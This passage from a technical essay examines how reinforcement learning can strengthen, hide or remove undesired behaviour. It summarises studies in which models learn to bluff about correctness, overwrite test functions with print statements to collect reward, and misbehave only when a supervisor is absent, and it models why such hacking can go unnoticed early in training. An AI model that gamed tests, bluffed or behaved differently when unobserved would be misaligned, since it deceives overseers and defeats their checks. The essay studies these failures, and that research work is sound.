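Epsilon-greedy exploration meets both conditions if ε = c/n, where n is the number of visits to the current situation and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The probability of a random move shrinks towards zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so every action gets infinitely many tries. With ε = c/n², the sum would be finite, so the agent would make only a limited number of random moves in each situation, and an action that did badly on its first try through bad luck might never be tried again. For softmax sampling, Singh and colleagues let the temperature fall as C/ln n, where C is the gap between the highest and lowest estimates in that situation.

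They proved that Sarsa with a GLIE scheme converges, with probability one, to the correct values and an optimal policy. The proof assumes that the agent keeps its estimates in a table, the step sizes shrink suitably, rewards have finite variance and the agent can get from any situation to any other. Q-learning's estimates converge under any scheme that keeps trying every action in every situation. If the scheme also meets GLIE's second condition, that the agent's choices become greedy in the limit, the agent's behaviour converges too, and the part of its undesired behaviour rate during training that comes from random exploration falls to zero.

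"Every action" in the first condition includes stepping off the cliff, so the agent has to keep falling forever, but less and less often. With c = 0.5, the chance of a random fall at a given edge cell is 1 in 800 on the hundredth visit and 1 in 80,000 on the ten-thousandth.

Singh and colleagues also examined exploration that never fades, such as a constant ε. Sarsa then converges to the best policy available to an agent with that much randomness, which at the cliff means the longer route unless ε is very small. They point out that this result is somewhat self-contradictory, because it requires step sizes that shrink to zero. In the limit, the agent keeps exploring, and risking accidents, without learning anything from it.

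Neither guarantee extends to neural networks, where an update made for one situation also changes behaviour in others. Also, the optimal policy is optimal only for the reward the designers wrote down.

### What learning removed in the gridworlds

The 2017 experiments of Leike and colleagues used small networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, but they still separate the accidents that learning removes from the undesired behaviour that it leaves in place. Their second agent, Rainbow, is an elaborate form of deep Q-learning. In all but one of the worlds, it began with entirely random moves. Its ε then fell linearly to 0.01 over 900,000 of its million training moves and stayed there, so its exploration was not GLIE. About 46% of all its moves were random. Much of any fall in the accident rate during such a run comes from the schedule, and the rate would have fallen somewhat even if the agent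 had learned little.

Learning reduced the undesired behaviour where that behaviour lowered reward. Both agents solved the island problem. In the whisky world, drinking gives the agent 5 points at once but makes 90% of its later moves random, which delays the 50 points at the goal. A version of Rainbow with Sarsa updates learned to walk around the bottle. The ordinary version, with Q-learning updates, kept drinking because it valued the whisky as if it could walk straight to the goal afterwards. At the cliff, ignoring its own randomness does not hurt a Q-learning agent once exploration stops, but in the whisky world it led to a bad policy because drinking makes the agent's moves random again.

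Training made the undesired behaviour systematic when the designers' reward did not account for it. Besides the boat, the tomatoes and the box, another example is a world where a supervisor is present in half of the attempts. Crossing one tile always shortens the route, but the agent loses 30 points for it if the supervisor is present, which the agent can see. An untrained agent would step onto the tile by accident whether or not the supervisor was there. Both trained agents learned to take the short route whenever the supervisor was absent. If the behaviour were measured only in supervised attempts, it would look like an early accident that training had corrected.

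Results from the lava world complicate the division between robust learning and missing rewards. Touching the lava reduces reward, and the agents learned to avoid it during training. But their low rate of touching lava did not carry over when Leike and colleagues shifted the bridge over the lava by one cell. In the new layout, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5, and some agents ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall for the whole attempt.

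The other result came from the room with two boxes and a hostile opponent, where the best strategy is to choose a box at random. Rainbow learned to walk into a wall and wait for epsilon-greedy exploration to push it left or right. This worked reasonably well while ε was high, because exploration supplied the randomness that the policy lacked, but poorly as ε approached 0.01. A2C, which can learn a random policy, solved the room almost optimally.

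### Exploration from a pretrained start

A language model that picked uniformly among 100,000 word-pieces would write almost nothing but gibberish. Its chance of producing one particular sentence of 20 pieces would be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Deceiving a user or rewriting a test file requires coherent text, which the model learns to write in pretraining. The early rate of an undesired behaviour therefore depends on how probable the earlier training made it, and hardly at all on the share of undesired answers among all possible answers.

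The model still explores by softmax sampling, with the network's score for each possible next piece in place of the Q estimate. The temperature sharpens or flattens the model's existing probabilities. If the model is choosing between two continuations and the undesired one has a probability of 0.1% at temperature 1, that probability rises to about 3% at temperature 2 and falls to about one in a million at temperature 0.5. Even a high temperature mostly makes the model's less common behaviours more frequent, and sampling becomes nearly uniform only at extreme settings.

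An early spike in a language model's undesired behaviour therefore seldom has the same cause as a gridworld agent's, because there is no ε that starts at 1 and decays on a schedule. If the prompts and sampling settings stay the same and the measured rate really rises, the updates must have changed the policy. Perhaps the behaviour earned more reward than the average answer, or it became more common along with something else that did. The rise and fall in OLMo-3-7B-Think needs an explanation of this kind.

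GLIE's first condition also fails, because a language model cannot try every possible answer. A gridworld agent with enough random moves will eventually try each bad action and learn how it affects reward, but a language model may finish training without ever producing a certain kind of bad answer. If the behaviour has probability p per answer and training does not change p, the chance of seeing it at least once in N answers is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

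### Safety training as a limit on what gets sampled

This dependence on the starting model might protect against harm. If safety training has made harmful answers very unlikely, reinforcement learning will rarely sample one and so will rarely reinforce it. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) call this a safety buffer. They tested it in April 2026 on 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The training was on-policy, meaning that each model learned only from its own current answers.

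The researchers used three simulated settings. In Therapy Talk, a therapy chatbot talks to people with ongoing problems such as heavy drinking. In Action Advice, a general chatbot advises people who are considering something harmful, such as taking up smoking. In the third, users ask political questions. Half the users were *gameable*, meaning they rewarded answers that encouraged or agreed with them. A language model played the users and gave each answer a satisfaction score from 1 to 10, which served as the reward. A different model scored how harmful the answers were, and the researchers recorded the difference in harm between answers to gameable users and answers to the rest.

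Each run used GRPO for 300 steps, with two prompts per step and five answers per prompt, and the researchers repeated it with three seeds. Each run therefore produced 3,000 answers, about 1,500 of them to gameable users. By the formula above, a harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 14% chance of appearing at least once among those 1,500, whereas one with a probability of 1 in 100 should appear about 15 times.

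The most direct evidence for the buffer comes from Eshuijs and colleagues, who trained the base versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, one from the Llama 2 family and one from Qwen1.5, in Therapy Talk. These versions had been pretrained but had no chat or safety training. Both became about as harmful towards gameable users as the smallest chat models. Chat models of the same size showed little or no such harm, so size alone does not explain the protection. But the chat versions had also learned to follow instructions, which may have made them better at playing a careful therapist. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of safety training from that of instruction-following, and it covers only two models in one setting.

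Across all 11 chat models, the effect of size depended on the setting. Larger models became less harmful in Therapy Talk (a rank correlation of −0.84, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as size rose), but more harmful in Action Advice (+0.81) and on political questions (+0.72). To find out why, the researchers changed Action Advice step by step until it resembled Therapy Talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. Larger models became less harmful than smaller ones, as in Therapy Talk, only once the researchers had also removed differences in writing style between the two groups of users. Larger models seem to be better both at responding to explicit cues that call for caution and at noticing from a user's tone that flattery will be rewarded.

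The models did not have to do harm to earn reward. In both advice settings, answers that asked the user questions also tended to earn higher rewards, and in Therapy Talk the larger models reached high rewards with much less harmful answers. This matters under GRPO because, if a model's five answers include a harmless one that pleases the user, that answer gets the positive advantage, and the harmful alternative may never become common enough to compete.

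A low starting rate of harm was a poor guide to the rate later in training. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began Therapy Talk with a gap in harm of zero. The 4-billion model stayed there for the first half of training, then rapidly became more harmful and ended with a larger gap than the two smallest models. When the researchers took 100 answers from each model before training, the gap did not significantly predict the models' differences in size, capability or sycophancy. A sample of 100 would usually miss a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000, but the 1,500 training answers would probably include it.

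They also measured how probable harmful answers were relative to safe ones under each starting model. Within a family, the more capable models generally assigned harmful answers a lower relative probability, including in the two settings where larger models later did more harm. A low starting probability can evidently delay a behaviour without preventing it.

The study's summary measure also doesn't distinguish transient from converged rates. Eshuijs and colleagues described each run by the largest gap it reached at any point, after smoothing over ten steps, so a model that was harmful for 30 steps and then recovered could get the same value as one that stayed harmful to the end. Because the runs lasted only 300 steps, the late rise in the 4-billion-parameter model may not have finished.

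The buffer should matter less when the training data do not come from the model. Supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers, for example, raises their probability no matter how rarely the model would have written them. Selecting which answers to train on can also weaken the buffer. The earlier study from which Eshuijs and colleagues adapted their settings trained on the best and worst 10 of every 160 answers, so an unlikely harmful answer that scored well had a good chance of being selected. Eshuijs and colleagues trained only with GRPO, so their claim that other methods bypass the buffer is based on a comparison with earlier work.

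## Behaviour that is learned first and unlearned later

A spike in undesired behaviour needs no random exploration. A behaviour with a fixed reward can spread while the average reward is low, then decline once better behaviour has raised it. The *replicator equation*, from evolutionary game theory, describes this competition. If $p_i$ is the share of rollouts that use behaviour i and $r_i$ is the average reward it earns, then

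$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r),\qquad \bar r=\sum_j p_j r_j$$

A behaviour's share grows in proportion to its reward minus the average reward. If the rewards stay fixed, the share at time t is the starting share multiplied by $e^{r_i t}$, rescaled so that the shares add to 1.

Suppose a language model has three ways of answering a programming question. Giving up earns a reward of 0. Writing code that recognises some of the tests and returns their expected outputs earns 0.6, although the designers do not want it. Solving the problem earns 1. At first, the model gives up 90% of the time, special-cases the tests 9% of the time and solves the problem 1% of the time.

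| Time | Giving up | Special-casing | Solving | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.06 |
| 2.5 | 63% | 28% | 9% | 0.26 |
| 4.9 | 23% | 43% | 34% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 14% | 86% | 0.94 |
| 15 | under 0.01% | 2% | 98% | 0.99 |

One unit of time is 100 updates at a step size of 0.01. Special-casing spreads until about time 4.9, when the average reward reaches 0.6, and then declines, though neither the grader nor the trick changes at that point.

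The height of the peak depends on how rare the good behaviour is at the start. If the model initially solved the problem only 0.1% of the time and gave up correspondingly more often, special-casing would reach 75% at time 7.2 before it declined. A tester who tracked both behaviours could predict the decline, because the ratio of solving to special-casing grows by about half in every unit of time from the first update, even while special-casing is still spreading.

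### Which algorithms follow the equation

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) relates the replicator equation to several learning algorithms. The equation is the small-step limit of Hedge, which multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its reward. Natural policy gradient corrects each update for how strongly the parameters affect the policy. Within a single state, it also follows the equation exactly if every action has its own adjustable score and the advantages contain no sampling error.

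The ordinary policy gradient does not follow it. In a softmax policy, it changes the score of action a by

$$\eta\,\pi(a)\,[r(a)-\bar r]$$

The extra factor π(a) makes rare actions slow to learn. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) derives the equation for GRPO when an answer is either right or wrong. With a perfect grader, the share p of right answers grows at a rate proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$, compared with $p(1-p)$ under the replicator equation and $[p(1-p)]^2$ under the ordinary gradient. When p is 1%, growth is therefore about 10 times slower under GRPO than under the replicator equation, and about 100 times slower under the ordinary gradient. GRPO recovers part of the lost speed by dividing by the standard deviation.

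The last stage of unlearning is slow too. Under the replicator equation, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks exponentially. In the model of Rad and colleagues, it shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the grader is perfect and more slowly, in proportion to 1/t, if the grader rejects some right answers. In the 1/t case, reducing a rate from 1% to 0.1% requires a run ten times as long.

### Stuck on the second-best action

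With two actions, all these methods move the policy in the same direction but at different speeds. With three, the factor π(a) can also make the best action less probable for a while. This can happen when the second-best action is more probable than the best one, because its score then rises faster and the best action's probability falls.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with three actions whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. They used exact gradients, so there was no sampling noise. When the best action started with a probability of 5% and the second-best with 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped those two probabilities, the policy moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to escape. Under the replicator equation, with the same swapped start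 and step size, the best action would overtake the second-best after about 40 updates.

Mei and colleagues proved that the policy converges to the best action from any start that gives every action some probability, so the second-best behaviour is, strictly speaking, transient. But a tester who examined the policy at update 3,000 would find the reward, near 0.9, and the rate of second-best actions both steady, and would have little reason to expect either to change.

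The detour can last longer when the best action starts out rarer. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proved that if the best of K actions starts with probability x, the ordinary method can need on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ steps. With three actions, that is on the order of 10,000 steps if the best action starts at 1%, and a million if it starts at 0.1%. The paper also found that if the learner reuses each batch of rollouts for about 1/x updates before collecting new ones, it avoids the detour and needs only about $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$ updates.

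An entropy bonus can also help. Mei and colleagues proved that it makes convergence exponentially fast, but a constant bonus leaves a permanent rate of bad actions.

These examples involve a single choice. When choices follow one another, the delays can compound. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a task with at most three actions in each situation, and started the learner with equal probabilities and exact gradients. They proved that the ordinary method can need at least

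$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to bring the average shortfall in value down to 0.07. Here |S| is the number of situations, γ is the discount on later rewards (above 0.96), and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The task contains a chain of key situations, and learning the right action in one of them takes at least on the order of the 1.5th power of the time needed two places earlier. If an early situation takes 1,000 updates and we ignore the constants, the later ones take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. A behaviour that is certain to disappear can therefore outlast any run that anyone could afford.

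Li and colleagues designed this task to be as hard as possible, so it does not show how long typical tasks take. Natural policy gradient, which they describe as underlying PPO, does not have this problem.

The same factor slows unlearning after a change in the reward. Hennes and colleagues tested a guessing game in which the opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. The ordinary method was slow to switch because by then it rarely guessed tails. When they added a useless third action, the ordinary method's losses relative to the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while those of Hedge stayed constant. Engineers who patch a grader late in training may face a similar delay, because the honest alternative could have become rare over thousands of earlier updates.

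### What has to be true for a model to unlearn something

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out how one GRPO step affects a choice between an honest answer and a bluff. If the model gives the honest answer to a question with probability h, a group of n answers to that question pushes the model towards honesty with an average strength of

$$(n-1)\,h(1-h)\,(\mu_{\text{honest}}-\mu_{\text{bluff}})$$

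where μ is the average reward of each kind of answer. The push then changes the answer to another question in proportion to how similarly the two questions depend on the network's parameters. Unlearning therefore has three conditions:

1. The model still samples both the undesired behaviour and a better alternative.
2. The undesired behaviour earns less than the alternative.
3. The update carries over to the situations in which the behaviour matters.

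Sampling fails when either answer becomes too rare. If a model bluffs 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight samples contain an honest answer. If it bluffs 99.9% of the time, only 0.8% do. The other groups contain only bluffs, so they provide no signal for choosing between honesty and bluffing.

The comparison of rewards depends on the grader. Rad and colleagues showed that GRPO suppresses wrong answers only if the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model writing Python, accuracy rose when they added too little noise to reverse this order and fell when they added enough to reverse it. This condition may not have held for OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose misconduct declined even though its checkable rewards barely measured it.

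Training a neural network on some questions can also change its behaviour on others, which does not happen with a table of action values. This carry-over lets the network unlearn a behaviour on questions it never trained on, but it can also spread a correction to questions where the correction is wrong.

### A task in which bluffing pays

*Honesty Is a Race* deals with claims that a program can check in only one direction. For example, tests can show that code has a bug but cannot prove that it has none. If training rewards a model for calling code correct whenever the tests find no fault, it also rewards the model for calling buggy code correct when the tests miss the bug.

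Bottman and Oblomkov mostly studied this with logic puzzles in a simple language called Datalog. Each puzzle lists some facts, some rules and a goal. For example, the facts might be p1 and p2, with one rule that derives p3 from p1 and p2 together, and another that derives p4 from p3. The goal p4 is then derivable, but it would be underivable if the last rule required p6 instead of p3. The model can answer DERIVABLE and give a proof, or answer UNDERIVABLE and list everything that follows from the facts.

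The reward was 1 for answering DERIVABLE with a valid proof, b for DERIVABLE without one, r for UNDERIVABLE with a correct list, and 0 for UNDERIVABLE with a wrong list. Most runs set b to 0.6 and varied r. On an underivable puzzle, DERIVABLE is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if the list is correct, which happens with probability p. Before reinforcement learning, p was 0.77 on puzzles with proofs two levels deep and 0.66 on puzzles three levels deep.

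The researchers compared two versions of the reward. Under the *checker*, a program examined each list and gave a reward of r if the list was correct. Under the *lottery*, an UNDERIVABLE answer to an underivable puzzle received r at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's p. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker gave more if the model got better at writing lists.

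A fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained with GRPO, using groups of eight responses and subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Honesty was measured as the share of 400 new underivable puzzles that the model called UNDERIVABLE when it always chose the most probable token. A run counted as surviving if its last honesty measurement was at least 60%, and as collapsed if it was at most 20%.

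### When a training step makes the model more honest

If underivable puzzles were the only ones, a step would favour honesty whenever an attempt earned more than a bluff, which means pr > b, or pr/b > 1. But the training set also contains derivable puzzles, on which DERIVABLE is the right answer. Under some simplifying assumptions, Bottman and Oblomkov proved that a small step increases honesty exactly when

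$$\tilde p\,\frac{r}{b}>1+\kappa,\quad\text{where}\quad \kappa=\frac{s\,c\,W_o}{b\,W_t}$$

- $\tilde p$ is the success rate of honest attempts, weighted towards puzzles on which the model still gives both answers.
- r and b are the rewards for a successful attempt and for a bluff.
- $W_t$ measures how undecided the model is on the underivable puzzles. It is the sum of h(1 − h) over them, where h is the probability of answering UNDERIVABLE. $W_o$ is the same sum over the derivable puzzles.
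- c is how much more the right answer earns than the wrong one on derivable puzzles, which is about 1.
- s is the carry-over. It compares how far an update on a derivable puzzle shifts the answer to an underivable one with how far an update on another underivable puzzle shifts it.

The term κ is thus the pull towards DERIVABLE that comes from the derivable puzzles. For the model trained on two-level puzzles, s was 1.03, so an update on either kind of puzzle moved the answers to both kinds almost equally. At the start, κ was about 2.7.

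This explains why runs just above pr/b = 1 first get worse. Early in training, the model sometimes calls derivable puzzles UNDERIVABLE. The updates correct this by making DERIVABLE more likely on all puzzles, so bluffing becomes more common. Within about 13 to 18 steps, the model almost always answers the derivable puzzles correctly, its groups on them no longer contain both answers, and κ falls close to zero. After that, whether bluffing rises or falls depends on the comparison between attempts and bluffs.

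On two-level puzzles, honesty in the checked runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%. The recovery began later than the condition alone implies. In one run at 1.07, $1+\kappa$ fell to $\tilde p r/b$ at step 13, but honesty in the training samples kept falling until step 34. The two sides of the condition stayed nearly equal for many of those steps, and the optimiser was also still applying a running average of earlier updates.

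The dip was much deeper on real code. The model could call a Python function correct, which always earned b, or call it buggy and give an input that made the function fail. At a ratio of 1.25, a 3-billion-parameter coding model recognised 66% of buggy programs at the start and 26% at step 10. Its recognition rate stayed between 0 and 1% from step 20 to step 60, then rose to 32% at step 80 and 39% at step 100. At a ratio of 0.95, the same model's rate fell to 0% by step 20 and stayed there through step 100. The two runs were within about a percentage point of each other from step 20 to step 60. Both would have passed a convergence test with a tolerance of 1 point and a window of 40 steps, although the run at 1.25 was about to recover.

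Bottman and Oblomkov then removed the correct programs from training, which sets κ to zero. At a ratio of 1.25, the dip disappeared and the model recognised 92% of buggy programs by step 10. But by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy, though it had judged 80% of them correctly before training. Rewarding honesty too heavily had a similar effect. At a ratio of 3, two code models judged only 45% and 52% of correct programs to be correct at the end of training, down from 80% and 74%. Each of these code results comes from a single run.

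### The race below the threshold

When pr/b is below 1, bluffing earns more reward on average, so honest attempts become rarer, but under the checker the remaining ones succeed more often. If the success rate p rises above b/r while honest attempts are still common enough to learn from, they become more common again. If they disappear first, training has none left to reinforce. Under the lottery, better lists earn no extra reward, so training does not push the success rate up.

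| Proof depth | pr/b | Seed | Checker: lowest | Checker: last | Lottery: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 30% | 85% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 2 | 6% | 68% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 3 | 48% | 78% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 4 | 39% | 83% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.93 | 1 | 40% | 76% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.93 | 2 | 7% | 35% | not run |
| 3 | 0.92 | 1 | 8% | 20% | 0–0.2% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 2 | 15% | 47% | 0–0.2% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 3 | 4% | 36% | 0–0.2% |

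The runs at 0.93 lasted 100 steps and the others lasted 160. At 0.80, the two-level runs collapsed with both seeds, even under the checker. At 1.07, both checked runs and the one lottery run survived. Below the threshold, there were nine pairs of checked and lottery runs. All the lottery runs collapsed, while five checked runs survived, two ended between survival and collapse, and two collapsed.

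The recoveries came from better attempts. In the four checked runs at 0.95, 90% of attempts were valid by the end of training, up 12 percentage points from the starting model. Only about 1 of those points came from the model avoiding hard puzzles.

The seeds at 0.93 show that an early measurement reveals little about the final outcome. Both runs were about equally honest through step 30, and the one that survived fell faster at first. Bottman and Oblomkov built a simulation of the race and fitted it only to runs outside this narrow band. One version gave a run at 0.93 a 15% chance of surviving, and another gave it a 59% chance. Before the three-level runs at 0.92 had finished, the simulation gave each checked seed a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and predicted that every lottery seed would collapse. No checked seed survived, and all three lottery seeds collapsed.

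A run labelled "survived" has not necessarily converged. Seed 4 at 0.95 was 72% honest at step 80, 42% at step 140 and 83% at step 160. With 400 test puzzles, the standard error is at most 2.5 points, so these are real changes in the policy.

Reinforcement learning changed the collapsed models' answers but left most of their internal distinction between derivable and underivable puzzles in place. Before this training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations on two-level puzzles. In ten collapsed models, the same classifier still ranked a random derivable puzzle above a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time.

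### The same reward after a different history

The race suggests a training schedule that Bottman and Oblomkov call "generous, then cut". Engineers first train under the checker at a ratio well above 1, which improves the attempts and settles the derivable puzzles. Once the success rate $p_t$ has risen enough that $p_t r/b>1$, they cut the reward for honesty to its intended level.

On three-level puzzles, the generous phase lasted 200 steps, rewarded only valid proofs and lists, and raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. The researchers then set b to 0.6 and r to 0.831, which gave a ratio of 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the improved one. In three seeds, the improved model stayed at least 67% honest for 160 steps and ended between 78% and 82%. The original model, trained with the same final reward from the start, fell to between 4% and 15% by step 40 and ended between 20% and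 47%.

On two-level puzzles, the schedule mainly removed the dip. After 100 generous steps and a cut to a ratio of 0.95, the model stayed 89% to 99% honest, while models trained at 0.95 from the start fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering. When the generous phase used the lottery, the success rate did not improve, and honesty fell to 29% after the cut before ending at 83%. Improving the attempts therefore mattered, and high initial honesty alone did not prevent the dip.

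The three-level comparison has weaknesses. The improved model had 200 more training steps, and all three of its seeds started from the same improved checkpoint. All three seeds trained at the final reward from the start also became more honest between steps 120 and 160, so the gap might narrow with longer training. The contrast was sharper in one respect at a lower reward (r = 0.725), where the original model was at 0% from step 60 to step 100, while the improved one fell to 18% and then rose to 38%. That comparison had one seed per model.

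### One reward, several end points

In the three-action example, the reward alone determines the limit, and the model converges on the best action as long as that action's starting share is not zero. This can fail when an action's value depends on how much the model has practised it, as in the race. With b = 0.6 and r = 0.737, an honest attempt earns 0.57 on average at a 77% success rate, which is less than bluffing earns, and 0.64 at an 87% success rate, which is more. A model that never attempts an honest answer does not improve, while one that keeps attempting can reach the success rate at which honesty earns more, so the same reward can sustain either behaviour.

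The starting point of training can affect how common a behaviour ends up, even when practice does not change the reward it earns. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between an honest method and a trick stays fixed if both earn exactly the same reward. In the GRPO model of Rad and colleagues, whichever of several equally good behaviours was most common at the start eventually takes over completely. In that model, the same reward could leave the trick at 0% or at 100%, depending on the starting checkpoint.

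The converged rate therefore depends on the reward, the starting checkpoint, the algorithm and, near a threshold, the seed. If an engineer changes the earlier training but keeps the same final reward, the old rate may not still apply.

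## Behaviour that appears late or comes back

Training can strengthen a behaviour for a long time before anyone notices it. Suppose a policy chooses between an honest answer and a trick that always earns Δ more reward. Under the replicator equation, the trick's share p grows at the rate Δp(1 − p). The *odds* of the trick, p/(1 − p), are the number of tricks for every honest answer, and the logarithm of these odds rises in a straight line:

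$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\Delta t$$

If one rollout in a million uses the trick at the start, the log-odds of the trick begin at −13.8. If they rise at a constant rate and reach zero at step 1,000, half of all rollouts use the trick at that step. The share is only 0.1% at step 500, when the log-odds are −6.9, and 99.9% at step 1,500. A tester who reads 1,000 answers at step 500 has a 37% chance of finding no trick, although it is already a thousand times as common as at the start.

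### Where real runs depart from the straight line

GRPO and the ordinary policy gradient are slower than the replicator equation at strengthening rare actions, so a trick stays too rare to notice for even more of the run. The table is for a trick that starts at a rate of one in a million and reaches 50% at step 1,000. The GRPO column uses the formula from Rad and colleagues for the case where the trick always passes the grader and the alternative never does.

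| Share of rollouts using the trick | Replicator equation | GRPO | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | step 500 | step 968 | step 999 |
| 1% | step 667 | step 990 | just before step 1,000 |
| 10% | step 841 | step 997 | just before step 1,000 |
| 50% | step 1,000 | step 1,000 | step 1,000 |
| 99.9% | step 1,500 | step 1,032 | step 1,001 |

How the starting share affects the wait also depends on the update rule. If the trick is a hundred times rarer at the start, the wait grows by a fixed 4.6/Δ under the replicator equation, but becomes about 10 times as long under GRPO and about 100 times as long under the ordinary gradient.

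All three formulas treat training as smooth, but a model learns from a limited number of rollouts. At 256 rollouts per step, an action with a probability of one in a million turns up about once in 3,900 steps. Until it is sampled, no reward strengthens it directly, though updates from other answers may change its probability. If it is then the only success in a group of 16 rollouts, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 3.9. The trick's share can therefore stay flat for a long time and then jump, and the timing depends partly on luck.

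*SimHack*, which mainly aims to forecast the onset of hacking, also gives some indication of how much onset depends on chance. It draws on 325 training runs covering 33 recipes for training small Qwen3 models on programming problems, with the onset threshold at 50%. For eight of the recipes, the researchers compared runs that differed only in their seed. The median onset of five runs differed from the median of five others with the same recipe by 23.5% on average. Some of the variation between recipes was systematic. Onset came sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem, as one would expect if it first has to find the hack by chance. Putting easy problems before hard ones also made hacking worse.

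The reward gap can also change during training. In the toy model of *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), longer training may reinforce rarer answers once the common ones have converged.

A behaviour that is common from the start does not show this delay. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes GRPO runs that began from a fine-tuned model for which 56.2% of the answers the grader accepted were already wrong. After 20 rounds of training, with only 320 sampled answers in total, that share was 97.8%. The grader's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, and all five seeds showed the same changes.

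### Failed hacking, retreat and return

A behaviour can also be common early, nearly disappear and then take over. The clearest example is Wu and Tang's test-rewriting experiment (April 2026). They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (about 3 billion). They chose these models because both came out before reinforcement learning with checkable rewards became a standard part of training, so any hacking was more likely to come from the experiment.

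The task was to solve medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. An answer earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested doing so. Training used GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 answers to each of 16 problems per step. With all five seeds, both models went through the three phases described earlier. They tried to hack the tests and failed until about step 10, turned to honest attempts until about step 25, and then returned to hacking, this time successfully, with print statements in place of real checks.

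The second phase could easily be mistaken for convergence to good behaviour, since it lasted about 3,800 rollouts, far more than most safety tests use. The average reward was still well below the 3.5 points available because the models had replaced one unsuccessful method with another that rarely worked. A method that worked every time could therefore still spread quickly.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because solving problems honestly earned so little reward. In one of two tests of this idea, they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi kept solving problems honestly and never entered the third phase, but Llama, which still solved fewer problems, returned to hacking.

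Easier problems differ from hard ones in other ways, so the second experiment kept the easier set and limited how much the models could learn from honest successes. At each step, at most C correct answers could contribute to the update, with C set to 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. With lower caps, hacking stayed low for less time and returned sooner in both models. The cap didn't change the problems or the available hack, so this is good evidence that hacking returns because reward for honest solutions is scarce.

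An honest answer that compiles and has a probability q of passing earns an average reward of 0.5 + 3q, while a successful rewrite earns 3.5, a lead of 3(1 − q). Versions of Phi and Llama trained without access to the tests solved 15.2% and 6.8% of the test problems, which would give the rewrite leads of about 2.5 and 2.8 points. Greater skill narrows this lead but removes it only on problems that the model always solves. Phi's good behaviour on the easier problems could therefore be a long but temporary plateau, and 200 steps are too few to rule that out.

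It is less clear why the second round of hacking was so much more competent than the first. Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned what a passing answer looks like from honest attempts between the two rounds. A simpler possibility is that a few answers used print statements early on, and this variant spread unnoticed while the clumsy one declined. If so, the apparent return was the late rise of a different behaviour under the same label. The learning rate also increased over the first 10 steps, so small early updates may have helped prolong the first phase.

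By the end of training, Phi hacked on 99.9% of the test problems when it had access to the tests, and Llama on 78.9%. Without access, they solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems, respectively. The return of hacking had therefore kept the models from learning much of the honest problem-solving skill that the same training could have produced.

Undesired behaviour can also come back for other reasons. Researchers training large open models on hackable coding tasks added a prompt midway through training that strictly forbade hacking. The hacking rate and the reward both fell but soon rose again, presumably because hacking was still rewarded. In another experiment, a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 learned to hack, then its reward fell to almost zero, and then it learned to hack again more robustly. Several long runs in that project followed this pattern. Nobody has explained it, and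 it may be due to a fault in the training process rather than a change in which behaviour is rewarded.

### Late rises in other experiments

In Qwen3-4B, hacking rose late without the early failures. The environment was similar, with medium and hard LeetCode problems, the same rewards for correct code, and a test function that the model could replace. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers. In every observed run without countermeasures, hacking answers outnumbered correct ones within about 80 to 100 steps.

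After 200 steps, the model hacked on 79% of the evaluation problems. Another 14% of its answers were correct but also replaced the test function. Models trained without the loophole almost never hacked. In their own setup, Wu and Tang found final rates of 79.0% for Qwen3-4B and 75.2% for the larger Qwen3-8B.

The growth formulas roughly estimate what an early test would have found. If hacking started at 0.09% of answers and reached 50% at step 90, its share at step 40 would be about 2% under the replicator equation, or about five hacks in a batch of 256 answers. Under the GRPO formula it would be about 0.3%, or probably one hack or none.

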